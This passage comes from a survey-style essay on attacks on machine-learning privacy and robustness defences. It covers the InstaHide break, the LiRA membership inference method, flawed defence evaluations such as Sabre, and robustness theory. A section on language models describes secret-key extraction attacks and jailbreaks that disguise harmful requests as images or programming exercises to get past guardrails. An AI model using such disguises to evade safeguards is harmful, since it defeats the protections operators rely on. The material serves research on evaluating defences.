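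In the last stage, they recovered the pictures. Averaging the encodings in a group gives a recognisable image, because the picture they share remains while the others blur into noise. To sharpen it, they read the blending weights off the published labels and used gradient descent to search for the 100 images that best fit all the encodings together. The results were nearly identical to the originals. Carlini put the cost of the rented computing time at less than $20.

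InstaHide's designers replied that the attack needs many encodings of each image, and that a model pretrained on public images would need fewer encodings. But Carlini and colleagues had a different attack that usually works on a single encoding if the attacker knows which public images the designers used, and it is reasonable to assume an attacker would know a public collection. The designers also noted that in many applications an attacker would see only the gradients computed from the encodings, and the first attack does not cover that case.

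They also proved, more generally, that no encoding useful for many tasks can provide the strongest kind of secrecy. If a classifier trained on encodings can tell cats from dogs, an attacker can use it to learn something about which picture was encoded. If the same encoding supports many unrelated distinctions of this kind, the attacker can combine the answers to tell the encodings of almost any two pictures apart. This does not mean that every such scheme is reversible, because telling two encodings apart is much easier than reconstructing a picture.

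InstaHide had no threat model in the strict sense. Carlini complained that its designers called it private without defining privacy, so there was nothing to refute until they released the challenge, four months after they began presenting the method. After InstaHide was broken, its senior designer, Sanjeev Arora, wrote that it was "never intended to be a mission-critical encryption like RSA". A month after the attack, InstaHide won second place and $50,000 in a competition with 208 entries, according to Princeton University's *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team for method to meld privacy*. The designers told Carlini that they had informed the judges of the attack.

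Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2022) found in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* that randomly altering the images as part of InstaHide's encoding easily defeated the published attack. They then designed a new attack that broke this repaired version too.

### The likelihood ratio attack

Few privacy defences fail as visibly as InstaHide did. For most, the evidence is a membership inference score, which is only as good as the attack behind it. In the same 2021 paper that argued against judging attacks by their accuracy, Carlini and colleagues introduced a much stronger attack, the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA. To test whether a model $f$ trained on a certain record, the attacker proceeds as follows:

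1. Collect data similar to the target's, and train many models on random samples of it, half of them with the record and half without. Researchers call these shadow models.
2. Ask each shadow model for its confidence $p$ in the record's correct label, and convert it to a score, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Raw confidences crowd together near 0 or 1, and the conversion spreads them into something close to a bell curve.
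3. Fit one normal distribution to the scores from models that had the record, with mean $\mu_{in}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{in}$, and another to the scores from models that did not.
4. Compute the target model's score $s$ for the record and compare how likely it is under each distribution:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s \mid \mu_{in}, \sigma^2_{in})}{\mathcal{N}(s \mid \mu_{out}, \sigma^2_{out})}$$

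5. Answer "member" if $\Lambda$ exceeds a threshold.

If the two distributions were exactly right, no other test based on the same score could find more members at the same false positive rate (by the Neyman–Pearson lemma).

The gain comes from comparing each record's score with the scores that the same record gets from models trained with and without it. Suppose an unusual photograph averages 6 when a model has trained on it and 2 when it has not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A target score of 5 is then about 55 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. For an easy photograph that averages 8 with training and 7.5 without, with the same standard deviation, a target score of 8 is only 1.13 times as likely for a member, which is almost no evidence. The older loss attack ranks records by the model's confidence alone, so it would pick the easy photograph first.

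On a CIFAR-10 classifier, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of members, the loss attack found none, and the best earlier attack found 2.2%. That best earlier attack had the lowest overall accuracy of any attack compared, 53.5%, because it made confident guesses only about outliers. LiRA's overall accuracy was 63.8% and the loss attack's was 59.4%, a difference that doesn't reflect how much more dangerous LiRA is.

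False alarms matter because an attacker usually has far more non-members than members to sort through. Suppose a medical model is trained on the records of 1,000 patients, and an attacker checks 100,000 people, including those 1,000. An attack that finds half the members at a false positive rate of 10% flags 500 members and 9,900 non-members, so it is right about fewer than one in twenty of the people it flags. An attack that finds only 8.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 84 members and 99 non-members. It is right about almost half of the people it flags, which makes it a much more serious breach for them.

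According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), researchers still widely consider LiRA the best attack at very low false positive rates among those that need only a model's outputs.

### Defences for tokenizers

In *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) applied the same idea to tokenizers, which split text into the pieces, or tokens, that a language model reads. A common type of tokenizer learns its vocabulary from training text by repeatedly merging pieces that often appear next to each other. Common words become tokens whatever the training text, but a rare string becomes one only if it occurs often enough, so an odd product name in the vocabulary suggests that the website using it was in the training text. The attack measures how much of a website's text consists of rare tokens and compares the result with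 those from shadow tokenizers that were not trained on that site.

One defence deletes the tokens that are most distinctive of the training websites. Jain and colleagues measured its effect by the chance that an attack ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. Against the defence, the original attack scored 0.548, close to guessing, but it scored 0.653 after they re-weighted its features for the defended tokenizer. Deleting tokens also causes text that contained them to break into more and smaller pieces, and an attack based on this fragmentation scored 0.694.

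Other defences did no better at realistic vocabulary sizes. Deleting every token that occurred fewer than 64 times held one attack's score to 0.609, but an adapted attack scored 0.761. Limiting each website's contribution worked on a vocabulary of 12,000 tokens, where the best attack scored 0.523, but failed on a vocabulary of 200,000, where the best attack scored 0.725.

These scores average over all false positive rates, including rates too high to be useful to an attacker. At a false positive rate of 1%, the new attack found only about 13% to 16% of members when the defence deleted uncommon tokens, while an older attack found 22% to 31%. The study clearly shows that the defences leave traces of the training data, but it is weaker evidence about how many websites an attacker could identify with confidence. Jain and colleagues did not test tokenizers trained with differential privacy.

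### One exposed person among 50,000

Even the true positive rate at a low false positive rate is an average, because it is the share of all members that an attack finds. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, consider this averaging the most important of three pitfalls in tests of privacy defences. The other two are using weak or unadapted attacks and comparing defences with badly tuned versions of DP-SGD.

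They illustrate the averaging with an absurd defence called "name and shame". It outputs 1 if a certain person's record was in the training data and 0 otherwise. This exposes that person completely and reveals nothing about anyone else. For everyone else the attacker can only guess, and so flags members and non-members at the same rate. The one exposed person is the attacker's only advantage. If $D$ is the full set of members and non-members in the test, then on average over random choices of the training set,

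$$\text{TPR} \le \text{FPR} + \frac{1}{|D|}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With 50,000 records the difference is at most 0.002 percentage points. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the usual test would report a true positive rate of no more than 0.102% and pass the defence as private. Adding more records to the test would make it look safer still, although the exposed person would be no better off.

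Real models also expose some training examples far more than others. Aerni and colleagues trained 20,000 classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's training images, so they could measure the risk to each image separately. Across the whole dataset, LiRA identified about 4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. For the most exposed image, it succeeded 99.9% of the time. The images most at risk were mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on dry land. A model can't learn the label of such an image from similar images, so it memorises the image.

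Training 20,000 models for every new defence is impractical, so Aerni and colleagues planted 500 vulnerable records, known as canaries, in the data and trained 64 models, each with a random half of the canaries. They measured the attack on the canaries alone. For an undefended model, canaries made by giving 500 images random wrong labels came close to reproducing the risk to the most exposed real image. Using the 500 most vulnerable real images as canaries understated that risk, with a combined figure of only 63%, because vulnerability falls quickly after the most exposed images.

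### Five defences re-tested

They applied this method to five defences, one of them in two versions. The table gives the share of members that attacks found at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The usual test used standard LiRA on ordinary images, while the stricter test used the best available attack on canaries chosen for each defence.

| Method | Classifier accuracy | Members found, usual test | Members found, stricter test |
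|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Self-supervised learning, SimCLR | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised learning, MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
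| No defence | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |

The usual test understated the risk to the most exposed records by a factor of 7 to 56.

HAMP has the same flaw as MemGuard. It trains the model to be less confident, then replaces its scores with random ones that keep the same ranking. Aerni and colleagues ignored the scores, submitted 18 shifted or mirrored copies of each image, and recorded which ones the model labelled correctly. This attack nearly tripled the share of members found among ordinary images, before they planted any canaries.

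Researchers have studied self-supervised learning as a privacy defence, though that is not its main purpose. It trains most of the network without labels to represent altered copies of an image in similar ways, then adds a simple classifier on top. Standard LiRA examines the classifier's confidence, but most of the memorising happens in the layers below. Aerni and colleagues instead measured how similarly those layers represented two altered copies of an image, which requires direct access to the layers. For SimCLR, this tripled the measured leakage on ordinary images. Mislabelling an image does not affect layers trained without labels, so the study used pictures from another dataset as canaries.

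Both columns use the standard LiRA attack for RelaxLoss, SELENA and data-free distillation, so the whole increase comes from looking at different records. RelaxLoss keeps the model's training loss above a set floor to prevent overfitting, but this did little to protect mislabelled images.

SELENA is the most instructive of the five because it came with a proof. It trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model to imitate their answers, using for each record only the models that were not trained on it. The proof shows that the group of 25 reveals nothing about a record to someone who queries only that record. But the final model also learns from the group's answers about other records. If a mislabelled picture has a near-duplicate in the data, the models trained on the mislabelled picture will tend to give the duplicate the same wrong label, which the final model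 then learns. Mislabelled canaries alone gave a true positive rate of 13.8%, and adding near-duplicates raised it to 52.7%. That is about the highest rate this method can reach when each duplicate is present only half the time. When the duplicates were always present, the rate was 99.7%.

SELENA's designers had thought near-duplicates with different labels unlikely in practice, but Aerni and colleagues found several in CIFAR-10, including a bird labelled "airplane" that closely resembles another bird. Their canaries still only approximate the worst case, and the pictures used against self-supervised learning did not come from CIFAR-10. The percentages may therefore overstate the risk to the most exposed image in the original dataset. The tests also covered only this one dataset. Neither limitation makes the usual test adequate, since it missed nearly all of the leakage.

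### Synthetic data

Data-free distillation ranked as the safest of the five defences under the usual test but second worst under the stricter one. In this method, a teacher model is first trained on the private images. A generator then produces synthetic images, and a student model learns to match the teacher's outputs on them. The student is never trained on a private image, and some researchers have argued that the method is private because the synthetic images do not look like the real ones.

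Yet the attack identified 72.2% of the mislabelled members through the student. The synthetic images do not carry the wrong labels, and Aerni and colleagues left the exact cause of the leak for later work. The leak could plausibly come through the teacher's answers, which can reflect what the teacher memorised. If so, comparing the images, by eye or with a similarity score, would not reveal it.

A similarity score for synthetic data can also miss one person's exposure if it averages over many records. Suppose a generator produces 50,000 patient records, and the score is their average distance from the nearest real record. Replacing a typical synthetic record with an exact copy of one patient's file lowers the score by only 0.002%. Reporting the smallest distance would catch the copy, but it would still miss information that leaks without a record being copied.

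### DP-SGD as the method to beat

Designers who give up a proof of privacy usually claim better accuracy than DP-SGD in return. None of the original papers on the five defences compared them with a version of DP-SGD more than 80% accurate on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues used recent improvements to DP-SGD and turned the noise down until accuracy was competitive. Attacks on the most exposed records found 2.7% of members at 88.3% accuracy and 9.5% at 91.1% accuracy. The 2.7% is about a tenth of the figure for HAMP, the best of the other defences.

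With so little noise, epsilon was above 3,000 for the first version and above 100 million for the second, which makes the mathematical guarantee worthless. The evidence for DP-SGD is therefore empirical, as it was for the other defences, and a better attack could raise its low figures. Aerni and colleagues tried three kinds of canary and knew of no attack on a finished DP-SGD model that did better than LiRA. Choquette-Choo and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2020 with different attacks. Of the defences they tried, only differentially private training and strong penalties on large parameters consistently reduced leakage, and both greatly reduced accuracy.

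DP-SGD's advantage disappears at the top of the accuracy range. When Aerni and colleagues pushed its accuracy to 91.8%, attacks identified 63.2% of the exposed members, more than with SELENA, which was also more accurate. They suspect that no method can protect the most exposed records at this level of accuracy without extra public data. Vitaly Feldman has proved that when a dataset contains many rare kinds of example, a model must memorise some of their labels to reach the best possible accuracy. If that applies to CIFAR-10, no defence can provide both full accuracy and privacy for everyone, and better tests can only reveal this sooner.

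## How research practice lets weak results through

Detailed instructions for testing defences have been available since 2019, but weak tests kept appearing in papers at leading conferences. Some researchers therefore look for the cause in how people write, review and correct papers. If they are right, more instructions will do little good until designers have a reason to follow them.

### The designer as attacker

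Usually, only the person who designed a defence attacks it before publication. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, written just after he and three colleagues had broken thirteen defences, Carlini (2020) describes the conflict of interest this creates. Someone who has spent six months building a defence has no reason to try seriously to break it, because success would leave them with a negative result that no conference wants. Carlini doesn't think anyone sets out to test badly, but strong attacks take time to develop and nobody demands them.

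Selective publication can distort the literature even when every researcher is honest. Suppose 100 groups each design a defence, 10 of the defences work, and half of the groups test thoroughly. Thorough testing exposes 45 of the 90 broken defences, and the groups that designed them drop them without publishing the results. The other 55 groups submit their defences to conferences. Only 10 of those defences work, so more than four in five are broken, and every broken one has passed only a weak test.

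Weak defences also get past reviewers. Carlini estimated that each of the three main machine learning conferences had recently received between fifty and a hundred defences, far more than the few specialists could check, so some got through by luck. Luck affects reviewing in general. Wetzer (2026) cites an experiment at NeurIPS, one of the three, in which 23% of submissions received different decisions when reviewed twice, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in the other review. Rejected authors can also submit elsewhere. A flawed paper with a one-in-five chance at each conference has almost an even chance of getting into at least one of three. Reviewers' load has not eased since Carlini's estimate. A list kept at Waseda University, compiled by an automatic classifier, has 2,806 new papers on adversarial machine learning from mid-September 2025 to the end of August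 2026, about eight a day.

Carlini also blames reviewers. He knew of good papers that claimed security only against a restricted attacker and were never accepted, because reviewers wanted very high accuracy against every kind of attacker. Nobody knew how to build such a defence, so a paper that claimed to have one was almost certainly wrong, and reviewers who insisted on it were selecting for mistakes. He doesn't say how many modest papers were rejected, and some were accepted. Cascade adversarial training, for example, got into a leading conference in 2018 with a reported accuracy of only 16% under attack. Still, his argument would explain why so many published defences claimed so much.

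### The Sabre case

In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the four leading conferences in computer security, accepted *Sabre*, in which Diallo and Patras (2024) proposed a defence that would filter adversarial noise out of an input and reconstruct the input before classification. They claimed that it worked even against an attacker with complete knowledge of the model.

Carlini (2024) pointed out in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that some of the results published for the Sabre defence were impossible. On MNIST, Sabre was reported to keep more than 60% accuracy against an attacker who could change every pixel by half the full range. Such an attacker can turn every image grey, which limits accuracy to about 10%. Elsewhere, the Sabre paper reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack. Diallo and Patras, who proposed Sabre,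 replied that it removes noise and so improves accuracy. Carlini answered that, if so, leaving the image alone would have been a stronger attack than the ones they used.

Sabre appeared robust because of one line in the code that tested it. When the code computed gradients, that line replaced Sabre's filtering step with a stand-in, which is the usual remedy when a step has no gradient. But the filtering step did have a useful gradient, and the stand-in hid it. When Carlini removed the stand-in and changed nothing else, robust accuracy fell to 0%.

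When Carlini told Diallo and Patras that he had broken the defence, they said that the released code was incomplete and published a new version. It added a rounding step that the paper had not mentioned. They explained that the step was not fundamental to the method and that they had left it out of the paper for lack of space. Carlini objected that the paper should have described the step if the defence was insecure without it. Rounding does need a stand-in, and this time the test didn't have one. Carlini added it, again by changing one line, and broke the defence a second time.

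Diallo and Patras then said that Sabre needed a further change to work on CIFAR-10. Carlini emailed them six times in six weeks asking for the code or a description, and asked the conference's programme chairs to help, without result. He published his account on 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference. Later that month, Diallo and Patras sent him new code with about 300 lines of changes, none of them documented in the paper, and he broke it by disabling one line. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) gives the technical details. Diallo presented Sabre at the conference as planned, and the Sabre paper is still listed in the proceedings.

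A reviewer could have rejected Sabre without running any code, because the impossible numbers were in its figures. The same conference had accepted a similar paper the year before. In that paper, the designers reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time when the attacker could change each pixel by 2.5 times the full range. Changing pixels by the full range is already enough to replace any image with any other. Carlini thinks the reviewers of both papers were either unable or too overworked to do the job. He compares them with someone asked to review a proof that P = NP, a famous open problem in computer science. Even a reviewer with no training in the subject would be suspicious of such a proof and ask for an expert, but the reviewers of these papers didn't know that a claim to have solved adversarial examples deserved the same suspicion.

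### How common are the faults?

Carlini picked these two papers for how bad they were, so they can't show how often review fails. Surveys that apply the same rules to many papers give a better idea, although most of them cover more than defences.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, listed ten common pitfalls and looked for them in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls.

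Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers at least in part. In 73%, the designers trained with information they would not have in practice, for example by letting test data influence the choice of features. More than half had an inappropriate threat model, which here means ignoring attacks on the learning system itself. The papers discussed only 22% of the problems found in them. When Arp and colleagues asked the papers' authors for comment, 49 of 135 replied. All 49 accepted that their paper might have at least one of the pitfalls, and they acknowledged 2.77 on average.

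Such a fault can have a large effect. Collections of Android apps tend to combine harmless apps from Google's store with malicious ones from Chinese app markets. Arp and colleagues trained a malware detector on such a mixture, and it caught 96.4% of the malware. When both kinds of app came from Google's store, it caught only 84.6%. One of its most important features for recognising harmless apps was the web address of Google's store, so it had partly learned where an app came from. Overall accuracy, which most readers would look at first, fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%.

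Most of the 30 papers use machine learning to detect things like malware and intrusions, and few propose ways to protect a model. They therefore show that reviewers at the best security conferences regularly miss faults in machine learning experiments, but not how often defences fail.

A reader who doubts a result can try running the code, if it is available. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) looked for code for all 744 machine learning papers they identified at the same four conferences from 2013 to 2022, and found it for 298. They allowed up to an hour to get each program working and up to ten hours to train a model, and counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure. The study took them about eight person-years.

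| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| No code available | 446 |
| Code did not run | 166 |
| Code ran, but files, settings or outputs were missing | 66 |
| Code ran and gave different results | 11 |
| Code ran and gave the same results | 59 |

(The rows add up to slightly more than 744 because of small inconsistencies in the published counts.) Only 8% of the papers passed, but very few of the rest definitely failed. Olszewski and colleagues could compare results for 70 papers, and 59 matched. Nobody can easily check most of the others, which is in a way worse than failing. Some conferences have set up committees to examine authors' code. Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant rise in the share of papers with code after the first such committee began work in 2020, though code that had passed a committee seemed to run more often.

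Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected defences against adversarial examples for *AutoAdvExBench*, which tests whether AI agents can break them. They searched nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted over ten years to the main public archive for such work, and used a language model to pick out 1,652 that seemed to propose a defence. They narrowed these to 211 that had public code, clearly proposed a defence and differed enough from one another. After a few hours' work on each, they could run the code from 46 of them.

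The fall from 1,652 to 211 doesn't measure how many designers share their code, because the language model let in some papers that weren't about defences and Carlini and colleagues deliberately dropped near-duplicates. The fall from 211 to 46 is a fairer measure of how much code still works. Often the code needed software libraries that had since gone out of date, or came without installation instructions. Carlini and colleagues stress that they are not calling these papers incorrect, but researchers must rebuild a defence whose code no longer runs before they can attack it.

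### Language models

Research on language models has added new ways to get a misleading result. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) looked for nine pitfalls in 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. About half of the papers study attacks on the models, and the rest use models for tasks such as finding bugs. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found.

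The most common flaw was not specifying exactly which version of a model the researchers had used. This affected 53 of the papers, and none of them mentioned it as a problem. A model's name is not enough to identify the version, because companies often update a model without changing its name, and volunteers distribute compressed copies of public models that behave differently from the originals.

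To measure the effect, Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key, told them not to reveal it, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 kinds of attack. One version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts and a later version in 16.1%. A researcher who tested the later version without a defence and the earlier version with one could report that the defence stopped 70% of successful attacks even if it had no effect. Two copies of CodeLlama, a public model for writing code, differed even more. They came from different distributors and were compressed to the same nominal precision, but one revealed the key in 15% of attempts and the other in 58%.

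A second problem is working out which attacks the defence itself stopped. A guardrail is a separate program that reads a request and blocks it if it looks harmful. The model behind it is also trained to refuse such requests, and the usual attack success rate doesn't show which of the two stopped an attack. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the attacks stopped by each separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. This is easy for anyone running the test, because a request blocked by the guardrail gets a fixed message instead of the model's answer.

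The guardrail's share of the refusals depended on what it was given to read. When the harmful request was written in a picture, a guardrail that reads only text blocked nothing, and all the refusals came from the model. When the attack was text that disguised the request, for example as a programming exercise, the guardrail blocked 28% to 30% of attacks and produced 41% to 45% of the refusals. In the last setting, the test program gave the guardrail the original, undisguised request, and the guardrail blocked 98% of attacks and produced 99% of the refusals. A real guardrail would not have the original request, because an attacker sends only the disguised version.

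Zhang and colleagues ran the same comparison on three kinds of defence. The table shows the attack success rate for one model, InternVL3-8B, and one disguise.

| Defence | No defence | Defence reads the attack as sent | Defence reads the undisguised request |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, a guardrail | 57% | 48% | 1% |
| ECSO, which can rewrite the model's answer | 50% | 48% | 12% |
| SemanticSmooth, which rephrases the request several times and takes a majority vote | 57% | 2% | 3% |

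SemanticSmooth was by far the best of the three against this disguise when all of them read what the attacker sent. A test that used the undisguised request would have ranked WildGuard slightly ahead. ECSO's largest measured benefit, on another model, shrank from 63 percentage points to 3, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

ECSO's gain came from its last stage, where the model writes a new answer, because the model was now answering the plain request without the attack. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that ECSO gained by judging the plain request more accurately, but further tests showed that its judgement barely changed.

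The fault is easy to make without noticing. The defence's original code has a single field for the prompt, so it can't distinguish the request from the disguised attack, and anyone who copies the code faithfully may copy the error. Four other released test programs and a widely used collection of attacks had the same design weakness. Zhang and colleagues found no other published result that the fault had inflated, so they call it a hazard rather than a field-wide error.

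Unlike the flaws missed by weak tests of image classifiers, this mistake could have been found without a stronger attack, by checking what each part of the system received.

### What sets this field apart

Researchers in every science need publications and seldom get them from negative results. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* cites a 2011 study that could fully reproduce only 6% of the medical studies it examined. Machine learning as a whole has similar trouble. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 2026 event where volunteers with coding agents examined 2,226 papers from one conference. An automatic judge found at least one confirmed claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or disputed claim in 23%. If these incentives are so widespread, they can't by themselves explain why defences have such a poor record.

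Careless evaluation does more damage here because its errors almost always favour the defence's designer. A careless drug trial may make a drug look better or worse than it is, but a careless attack can only make a defence look stronger. The less effort designers put into attacking their own defence, the better their reported results. Reproducing the results does not solve this problem. Anyone who ran Sabre's original code would have obtained the same inflated accuracy, because the error was in the code. Olszewski and colleagues acknowledge that a reproducibility study like theirs cannot detect such errors.

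Claims about defences are easier to refute than claims in most sciences. A sceptic can settle the matter by breaking the defence, sometimes in an afternoon, rather than having to run a new study and argue about why its results differ.

Incentives also don't explain why adversarial training worked, since its developers needed publications as much as anyone. Bad incentives, like weak tests, can explain how broken defences get published, but not why researchers found so few that work.

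### After a break

According to Carlini and colleagues, researchers don't generally consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so attack papers tend to break eight, nine, ten or thirteen at once. Published attacks had defeated about thirty peer-reviewed defences, equivalent to only about 2% of the number of candidate defences they had collected. Most of the others have probably never faced a determined outside attacker. After breaking the Sabre defence, Carlini offered to buy dinner for anyone who beat him to breaking the next such defence published at a leading security conference.

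A successful attack on a published defence seldom changes the official record. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that journals can force a retraction or print a correction, but the big machine learning conferences generally have no editors who can do either once a paper is accepted. The conferences leave this to the authors, who rarely withdraw anything.

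One example is a privacy defence that won an Outstanding Paper award at a leading conference in 2022. Its designers claimed that condensing a dataset into a few synthetic examples protects the privacy of the people in it. Carlini and others replied that the method gave no more privacy than a naive alternative, that DP-SGD was better, and that the proof assumed something stronger than the result it was meant to prove. They had no official place to publish their reply alongside the original paper. Critiques published elsewhere get little attention. For example, a rebuttal of one well-known theory of adversarial examples has 2% as many citations as the paper it answers.

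Researchers therefore reuse ideas that have already been broken. In 2020 Carlini found defences failing for the same reason as defences from two years earlier, even though their designers had argued at length that the new ones avoided the problem. An extra component of the defence Sabre relied on rounding six years after Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had published a way around it. The privacy defence HAMP disguised confidence scores after attacks on MemGuard had shown that this doesn't work.

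Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to review and publish refutations on equal terms with other papers, and to let the original authors take part in the review. Refutations would need checking too, because critics also gain from a striking result. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* describes an attack whose code let it change pixels by up to 160/255, twenty times the stated limit. When the attack kept to the limit, the defence it had supposedly broken retained some of its robustness.

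## The view that robustness itself is hard to achieve

Robustness may be so much harder to learn than accuracy that few defences could have worked, however well researchers tested and reviewed them. In that case, honest testing would have kept most of the broken defences out of the literature but would not have produced many sound ones. Several theorems and the slow progress of adversarial training, the method that has held up best, support this view.

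### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues changed the goal to making the loss small on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the designer's. If the whole expression came out near zero, almost no image would have an allowed alteration that fooled the network, whatever method the attacker used. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it:

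1. Take a batch of training images and run projected gradient descent on each, for seven steps from a random starting point, against the network as it currently stands.
2. Compute the loss on the altered images, using their correct labels.
3. Adjust the parameters to reduce that loss, then repeat with the next batch.

Step 3 treats the altered images as fixed, although the worst-case images depend on the network. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut for smooth functions when the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, but the loss under attack still fell steadily during training.

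Adversarial training survived the attacks that broke its rivals largely because it produces an ordinary network with different parameters. It adds no rounding step, random component or second network to clean the image, any of which could hide the gradient, so standard attacks can use its gradient as they would any other network's. The designers also run a strong attack on the network throughout training. When Mądry and colleagues instead trained with a one-step attack at the full permitted size, the network fitted the narrow range of images that this attack produces and had no robustness against attacks that take many small steps. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) says that, among defences without a proof, only adversarial training "has stood the test of time".

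Mądry and colleagues also found an early sign that a network must be larger to be robust than to be accurate. Small networks that could learn to read ordinary handwritten digits learned nothing useful from adversarial training and gave the same answer for every image, while larger networks succeeded. A robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary between classes than an ordinary one, because the boundary must separate every permitted alteration of the training images as well as the images themselves.

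### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed an artificial task in which no method can achieve robustness without this loss of accuracy.

Each example in the task has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Suppose there are also 10,000 weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $0.02y$ and variance 1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 still has mean $0.02y$, and its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. The average has the wrong sign only when it falls more than two standard deviations to the wrong side of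 its mean, so its sign matches the label about 97.7% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.04, a small amount next to the ordinary variation of 1, can move the mean of the average from $0.02y$ to $-0.02y$. This reduces the accuracy of the averaging classifier to about 2.3%. The same shift cannot change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses that feature alone is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. No classifier can do better under attack. Robustness here therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by at least 2.7 percentage points.

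Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit for every classifier in between. If the strong feature is right with probability $p$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p} \times \text{ordinary error rate}$$

With $p = 0.95$ the multiplier is 19, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary examples can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can reach at most 76%.

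The multiplier of 19 comes from pairs of examples that look alike. An attacker can take a positive example whose strong feature is correct and shift its weak features until they resemble those of a negative example. The result looks just like an unaltered negative example whose strong feature is wrong, so a classifier has to give both the same answer and gets one of them wrong. The attacker can do this to 95% of positive examples, but only 5% of negative examples naturally have a wrong strong feature. Each percentage point of ordinary error therefore allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

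More training data would not help, because the same trade-off exists even when this task's data distribution is known exactly. Real data need not contain such pairs, but Tsipras and colleagues saw similar behaviour in simple classifiers of handwritten digits. As they let a classifier use more of the weakly informative pixels, its ordinary accuracy rose and its robustness fell.

### More data

In other tasks a classifier can be both accurate and robust, but only after far more examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes whose examples each consist of $d$ numbers. The averages of the two classes are exact opposites, and each example is its class average plus a good deal of random noise. They set the noise so that a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% accuracy. To be equally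 accurate against an attacker who can shift each number by $\varepsilon$, a learner needs a number of examples proportional to

$$\varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor, once $\varepsilon$ is large enough to matter. With substantially fewer, no learning method of any kind can do much better under attack than always giving the same answer.

A classifier that learns from one example uses that example's numbers as its weights, and most of each weight is noise. When the classifier adds up thousands of weighted numbers from a new example, the noise mostly cancels out. An attacker can prevent this by shifting every number in the new example against the sign of its weight, so that all the shifts push the total the same way. Averaging more training examples reduces the noise in the weights, which leaves the attacker less to exploit.

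Experiments on photographs fit this account. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified essentially all of its training images under the attack, but only 47% of new images. Without the attack, it classified about 87% of new images correctly.

The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed examples in which every number is either +1 or −1. Rounding each number to the nearer value removes any small shift, so one training example is again enough. Handwritten digits in MNIST are mostly pure black or white, and adding a rounding step to the network greatly reduced the data it needed for robustness. Success on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on photographs.

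### Larger networks

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, related robustness to the size of the network. They measured it by the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. A small constant means that small changes to an image cannot move the output far. For a network $f$ with $p$ parameters, trained on $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each, they proved that with high probability

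$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

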